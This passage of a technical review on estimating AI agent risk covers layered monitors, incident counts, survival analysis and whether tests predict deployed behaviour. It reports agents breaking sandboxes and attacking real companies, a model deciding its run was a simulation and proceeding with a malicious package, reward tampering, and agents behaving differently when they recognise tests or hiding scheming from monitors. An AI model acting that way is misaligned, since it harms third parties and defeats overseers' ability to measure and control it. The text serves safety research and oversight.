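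- The same policies shape how developers, agents, reviewers and monitors work. Pressure to be productive can loosen all of them together, as exceptions accumulate and staff remove alarms that have not caught anything.
- When the company installs a new model, its monitors are still adjusted to the old one.
- Agents read code and tests that earlier agents wrote, so their mistakes can gradually become the standard for judging new work.
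- A human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and may only confirm what the agent says it did. Anthropic's offline monitor failed in much the same way.

Carlucci and colleagues also point out that monitors often read a session only after it ends, so a warning may come after the company has accepted the code. Another method, which checks published safety policies for gaps, showed that the policies give someone the authority to expand a model's use before an audit but give nobody the authority to reduce it.

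The objection is strongest against models that treat $p$ and $\beta$ as fixed. Suppose five layers each keep missing 10% of events, but looser policies raise $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5. The accident risk of a 100-hour run would rise from about 1% to almost 10%, yet testing each layer separately would show no change. A probability model can include this drift, just as the model of the race between harm and response includes delays, but only after someone has thought to look for it. STPA and FRAM help analysts find such possibilities.

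Carlucci and colleagues deliberately avoid estimating how likely each danger is or ranking the dangers, because they lack data on frequency and severity. They also have not confirmed that the four patterns occur in real companies. FRAM assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards, so it would not cover an agent that looks for ways around them. A company deciding whether to allow a 100-hour run or buy a second monitor still needs probabilities. It can estimate these from past incidents for deleted files and unauthorised access, but there are no such incidents for a catastrophic loss of control.

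The two kinds of analysis therefore answer different questions, and Carlucci and colleagues present their methods as a supplement to tests of the models themselves. They recommend that companies regularly report how long staff take to act on alerts, the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to check. If several of these figures rose together, that would be a reason to measure $\beta$ again.

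## Estimating the rates from incidents and tests

The formulas in the earlier sections require a rate of hazardous events, a miss rate for each safeguard, and the share of common failures. Companies can estimate these from experience and tests, but both provide less information about rare accidents than one might expect.

### What accident-free hours can prove

Suppose that accidents occur at a constant rate of $\mu$ per hour. The chance of having none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\mu N}$, which falls to 5% when $\mu N = \ln 20$, or almost exactly 3. A company that has seen no accident in $N$ hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that

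$$\mu < \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a test produces no accidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the accident rate, at 95% confidence, of three divided by the number of hours tested. The true rate may be far lower. After 10,000 hours without an accident, the limit is about one accident per 3,300 hours, so a 100-hour run could still have a 3% risk.

The company in the earlier example tolerates an accident in one 100-hour run out of 10,000, or one per million hours. To show that its agents meet this limit, it needs three million hours without an accident, which would take one agent 342 years and 1,000 agents 125 days. One accident raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

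The calculation also assumes that the company notices every accident and that future work resembles past work. If it notices only half of its accidents, it needs twice as many hours. Strictly speaking, the count of hours restarts with each new model. Running 1,000 copies of one model on the same job may also provide much less evidence than running them on 1,000 different jobs.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how badly this approach works for software that must almost never fail. Suppose that, before any testing, an assessor considers every failure rate equally plausible. After $N$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

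$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\mu(N+t)}\,d\mu}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\mu N}\,d\mu} = \frac{N}{N+t}.$$

Setting $t = N$ gives one half, so after three million hours without a failure, the chance that the next three million will also be free of failures is only 50%. Critical aircraft systems are required to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and testing them to that level would take more than 100,000 years. Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

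Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers developed, uses such knowledge without asking for a probability for every possible rate. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious level $\mu_0$. To support the weaker claim that the rate is no higher than $\mu_1$, the method assumes the least favourable case consistent with that statement: the rate is exactly $\mu_0$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise just above $\mu_1$. After $N$ clean hours, the confidence in the weaker claim is at least

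$$\frac{\theta e^{-\mu_0 N}}{\theta e^{-\mu_0 N} + (1-\theta)e^{-\mu_1 N}}.$$

The table takes $\mu_1$ as one accident per million hours and $\mu_0$ as one per ten million.

| Initial confidence $\theta$ in the ambitious level | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence in one per million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more test hours than the rule of three requires. Only higher initial confidence can reduce the hours below that, and nobody has an accepted way to justify a figure such as 90% for AI agents. The method is still useful because it shows how much of a safety claim comes from the test and how much comes from what the assessor already believed.

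Measuring the links of the chain separately is faster. At one hazardous event per 50 hours, 5,000 hours of work yield about 100 events, enough to estimate their rate to within roughly 20%. If a layer stops 29 planted events in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten, so five layers need 145 successful tests. But multiplying the five results assumes that the layers fail independently. To show directly that the five layers together let through no more than one event in 20,000, the company would have to plant about 60,000 events and have none get past all five. It would also have to know that the planted events are as hard to stop as real ones.

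### Why incident counts are not rates

Unusually, Anthropic reported how many runs it searched for attacks by its own models on real companies. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

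Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments and many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A program looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

| Runs or transcripts searched | Runs with an attack | Apparent rate |
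|---|---|---|
| 141,006 in the July review | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million flagged in the wider search | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million in the wider search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, although the models and their behaviour are the same. Most of the added transcripts came from runs that never had both an unreachable target and an open internet connection. A useful estimate needs the number of runs that had both. Four of the seven attacks came from repeated runs of one exercise. The attack rate for that exercise was 40% if Anthropic ran it ten times in all, but 0.4% if Anthropic ran it 1,000 times.

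The wider search may also have missed incidents. It found all four known ones, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would do that one time in 20, so this result doesn't rule out that the search misses half. Outsiders might not have caught the missed incidents either, since the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed the attacks.

Counts for recent months are also too low because some incidents are detected and disclosed late. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal on June 18, and according to Bouke, OpenAI detected this on August 11 and disclosed it on September 24. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two cases that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later. OpenAI published six reports on September 16 together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*,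 a voluntary scheme in which the company decides what to disclose. By October 16 it had published 19, but most of the cases dated from May or June. A plot of cases by disclosure date would show a surge that autumn because OpenAI was publishing more.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and has added to the list since.

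| Source of the incidents | Number | How they got onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | Staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic described them in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI described them in enough detail |
| Companies that asked to stay anonymous | 2 | The companies volunteered them |

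Anthropic's models account for half of the list at least partly because Anthropic publishes long reports about them. METR notes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only weakly reassuring, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

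A count of zero may also reflect incidents that the monitor missed. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reported that about 1,000 conversations inside OpenAI had triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none had triggered the highest level. The monitor had flagged every conversation that staff reported independently. This is a useful check, but staff probably notice the more obvious cases, and the highest level covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, which an agent would try to hide.

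Public databases are broader still, and they count different things. Globaia, which keeps a sample of 148 AI incidents on its website, lists more than 14,000 entries for the OECD's monitor and more than 5,000 for the AI Incident Database. An incident dated July 2026 is number 1633 in the AI Incident Database, so the 5,000 entries are probably news reports rather than separate incidents. That entry also combines reports about agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and about tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, 700 participating agents, or the roughly 17,600 automated actions that Hugging Face found, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

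Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents. They argue that New York's new AI law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that developers of freely downloadable models often cannot see what happens to the models after release. Incident reports also lack the number of runs needed to calculate a rate. METR's proposal for independent investigations would help by letting outside researchers search a company's training data for similar incidents and count how many occurred in a known number of runs.

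### What 102 evaluations recorded

Evaluations have a known number of runs, so they should be better suited than incidents to estimating rates. Bouke checked this for 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026, alongside the 22 incidents.

| What the evaluation recorded | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stops, as an outcome of their own | 26 | 11 |
| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
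| Exhausted budgets, separately from failures | 10 | 10 |
| Step-by-step records, released to others | 20 | 6 |

Most of the evaluations (87) recorded out-of-scope effects or broken specifications, but only 20 of those also treated safe stopping as a full outcome. When an evaluation doesn't record blocked attempts, an analyst can't tell a cautious agent from a reckless one in a secure sandbox. When it counts exhausted budgets as failures, nobody can work out how many runs were still going at each attempt, and that number is the denominator of every hazard rate. The evaluations also used 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget.

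No evaluation recorded all the data needed for the model of competing endings. The 840-trajectory study of reasoning effort came closest. It recorded attempted and successful violations and distinguished exhausted budgets from failures, but it did not record whether agents stopped on their own.

The individual counts are approximate. A second reader worked through 30 of the evaluations, and the two readers agreed on the unit of an attempt in only half of them. For the incidents, they agreed on whether the task had been possible in 55% of cases, and they disagreed on the rest mainly because the reports were vague. Bouke's questions also favour Bouke's own model. Still, no evaluation would have been complete even if every doubtful answer had been resolved in its favour.

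The incident reports have a similar gap. Of the 22 incidents, 19 involved an open internet connection that should have been closed, but the reports don't include the number of forbidden actions the sandboxes had blocked beforehand. Only one incident happened in ordinary deployment, which could mean that deployment is safer or that companies examine their own tests more closely than their customers' work.

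Bouke proposes a log with one row per attempt. Its main fields are:

| Field | What an analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| Run, model, task and group of agents | Identifying runs that may not be independent |
| Whether the task was possible within the limits | Separating impossible tasks from the rest |
| Budget, and whether the agent knew it | Judging whether the rates hold under another budget |
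| Number of the attempt, in a fixed unit | Seeing whether the risk changes during a run |
| Event at this attempt, if any | Estimating a separate rate for each kind of ending |
| Whether a forbidden action took effect | Separating the agent's conduct from the barriers |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether that worked | Detecting a broken stop command |
| Whether the run was cut off by its budget | Counting correctly how many runs were still going |

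Such a log has to include uneventful runs, because a company that keeps detailed records only after something goes wrong can study causes but cannot calculate a rate.

### Estimating risk from five runs

Suppose a company has logged five runs with a budget of five attempts and wants to know the chance of an out-of-scope effect within that budget.

| Run | Was the task possible? | Attempts | How the record ends |
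|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 2 | Out-of-scope effect |
| B | Yes | 3 | Finished |
| C | Yes | 3 | Power cut while still going |
| D | Yes | 4 | Out-of-scope effect |
| E | No | 5 | Budget used up while still going |

Runs C and E are censored, so survival analysts count each one only for as long as the company observed it. Dividing the two runs that had an effect by all five runs gives an estimate of 40%, but this treats run C as safe for all five attempts, although the company watched only three.

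The Kaplan–Meier estimator does this for a single kind of event. At each attempt, it estimates the chance of an event by dividing the number of events by the number of runs still under observation. It then multiplies together the chances of getting through each attempt without an event. Five runs were under observation when run A had its effect, and two when run D did, so the estimated chance of avoiding an effect is $\tfrac45 \times \tfrac12 = 40\%$ and the estimated risk is 60%. This estimate is too high because it treats run B, which had finished, like run C, which might have gone on to cause harm.

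The Aalen–Johansen estimator treats finishing as a competing ending. For each attempt, it multiplies the share of runs still going that have an effect by the chance that a run gets that far without ending in any way, then adds the products.

| Attempt | Runs observed | Effects | Finished | Chance of still going afterwards | Risk of an effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
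| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 50% |

At attempt 4, a run has a 60% chance of still going, and half of the observed runs have an effect. This adds 30 percentage points to the estimated risk, bringing it to 50%. The estimate assumes that the power cut was unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If an engineer had stopped run C because it looked dangerous, the true risk without that intervention would probably be higher than 50%.

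Discrete-time hazard regression estimates how conditions change the risk. The analyst makes a separate row for each attempt, 17 in all, and fits

$$\ln\frac{h_i(k)}{1-h_i(k)} = \alpha_k + \beta x_i,$$

where $h_i(k)$ is the chance of an effect in run $i$ at attempt $k$, $\alpha_k$ is a baseline for that attempt, and $x_i$ is 1 if the task was impossible and 0 otherwise. With one baseline for all attempts, the calculation is easy to do by hand. The impossible tasks had one effect in seven attempts, odds of 1 to 6, and the possible ones had one in ten, odds of 1 to 9. The odds ratio, $e^\beta$, is therefore 1.5, though five runs are obviously far too few to establish it.

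Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied Kaplan–Meier curves and this kind of regression to 84,540 trajectories from eight mostly small or older models. They adapted an experiment with children in which, at each of 20 steps, an agent could eat one marshmallow or wait, and those who waited to the end got two. Overall, 17.6% of the agents gave in, including 6.2% at the first step. After that, the hazard rate averaged about 0.7% per step. An analyst who assumed that the first step's rate would stay constant would have predicted that 72% would give in.

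How the rate changed over time also differed between models. It stayed low and nearly constant in some, peaked early in others, and peaked both early and late in Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small. Agents told to act as a child had 8.65 times the odds of giving in at each step compared with agents told to act as an adult. Letting agents see one another's choices made no measurable difference. The event studied, eating an imaginary marshmallow, is harmless, and the study didn't have to separate competing outcomes because it had only one kind of event and a fixed end. But it shows that per-step estimation works on a large scale when the records exist.

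### A simulation of the Hugging Face attack

Without such records, an analyst can assign the probabilities by judgement. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, did this for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Their model requires five events in sequence: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut, escapes its sandbox, obtains usable access, keeps that access, and avoids detection. Each has a probability that depends on features such as the agent's capability and the weakness of the safeguards, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the probability $p$ that detection fails follows from

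$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.4 + 2.3\,w_M + 1.2\,w_A,$$

where $w_M$ is the weakness of monitoring and $w_A$ that of the authorisation checks. The computer drew random values for the features and simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Runs with an external incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% |
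| All strong | 0.30% |

Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages come from the assumed constants. With every feature at its average value and weak safeguards, the five probabilities multiply to about 2.1%. Lowering the constant term in each equation by one reduces this to 0.1%, and raising each by one increases it to 16%. The public record of the attack gives no clear reason to prefer any of these choices.

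Ozer and colleagues put more weight on the ranking. They varied every constant at random by up to 25% in either direction, and in all 300 trials the combination of strong safeguards came out best and the weak safeguards worst. But the equations guarantee this, apart from random noise, because every weakness raises the probability of at least one stage and a 25% change can't make a positive constant negative. Similarly, monitoring beats isolation because it appears in two of the equations and isolation in only one. The ranking therefore follows from the assumption that safeguards help, and the simulation could not have shown that two of them fail together.

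Their check against real data is also weaker than they suggest. An earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues found tampering with rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. Ozer and colleagues conclude that their results are not off by orders of magnitude, yet their 2.5% figure for weak safeguards is 18 times higher. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure. Capability correlated most strongly with incidents, followed by weak monitoring. Authorisation came last, although the abstract lists it among the strongest influences.

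### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Even a rate estimated from complete records may not apply outside the test. One reason is that an agent may recognise a test and behave better in it. Suppose that it recognises a share $r$ of tests and always acts safely in those. Then $N$ clean tests are worth only $(1-r)N$, and the rule of three gives a limit of

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)N}.$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% if the agent recognises none of them as tests and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers, and that there is no reliable scientific way to prevent this.

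Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises. Discounting those results entirely because the models had called the situation fake would mean taking their stated reasons at face value, and the incident with Claude Mythos 5 is a reason not to. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

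Anthropic tested how much this belief mattered by restarting the run with altered evidence. When the evidence made a simulation less plausible, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of the model saw single outputs from the run without the earlier context, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. A model's statements about being in a test are therefore a poor guide to whether it would act differently outside one.

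A test also covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The company's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious, and it considers building evaluations that represent behaviour in deployment to be an unsolved problem.

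Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that this limitation can't be removed in general. If a tester can see only how an agent responds to each context, then for any context the tester hasn't tried, there are two agents that behave identically in all other contexts, one of which does something dangerous in the untried one. In their construction, an agent that remembers ten symbols, each with ten possible values, can pass through more than ten billion contexts. The tester has to try all of them to be certain that the agent is safe, and real agents remember hundreds of thousands of symbols.

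This is a worst case, and Franco and Gershenson discuss weaker definitions that a company could use in practice. An agent could count as safe if the chance of a dangerous action within $h$ steps stays below some limit, given how often each kind of task comes up. Random tests can support such a claim, but only for the same mix of tasks. Another definition limits the hazard rate at every step. Franco and Gershenson consider this the natural choice for accidental harm, but it requires evidence about late steps as well as early ones.

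A company can partly check whether rates measured in tests carry over to real work by comparing events common enough to count in both, such as blocked commands. If the rate predicted from tests is two blocked commands per 1,000 tool calls and customers' agents produce ten, the test tasks differ from real work in some way that affects the rate. Agreement would be encouraging, but the rates of rare events could still differ, because an agent has less reason to behave differently in a test when little is at stake, as with blocked commands.
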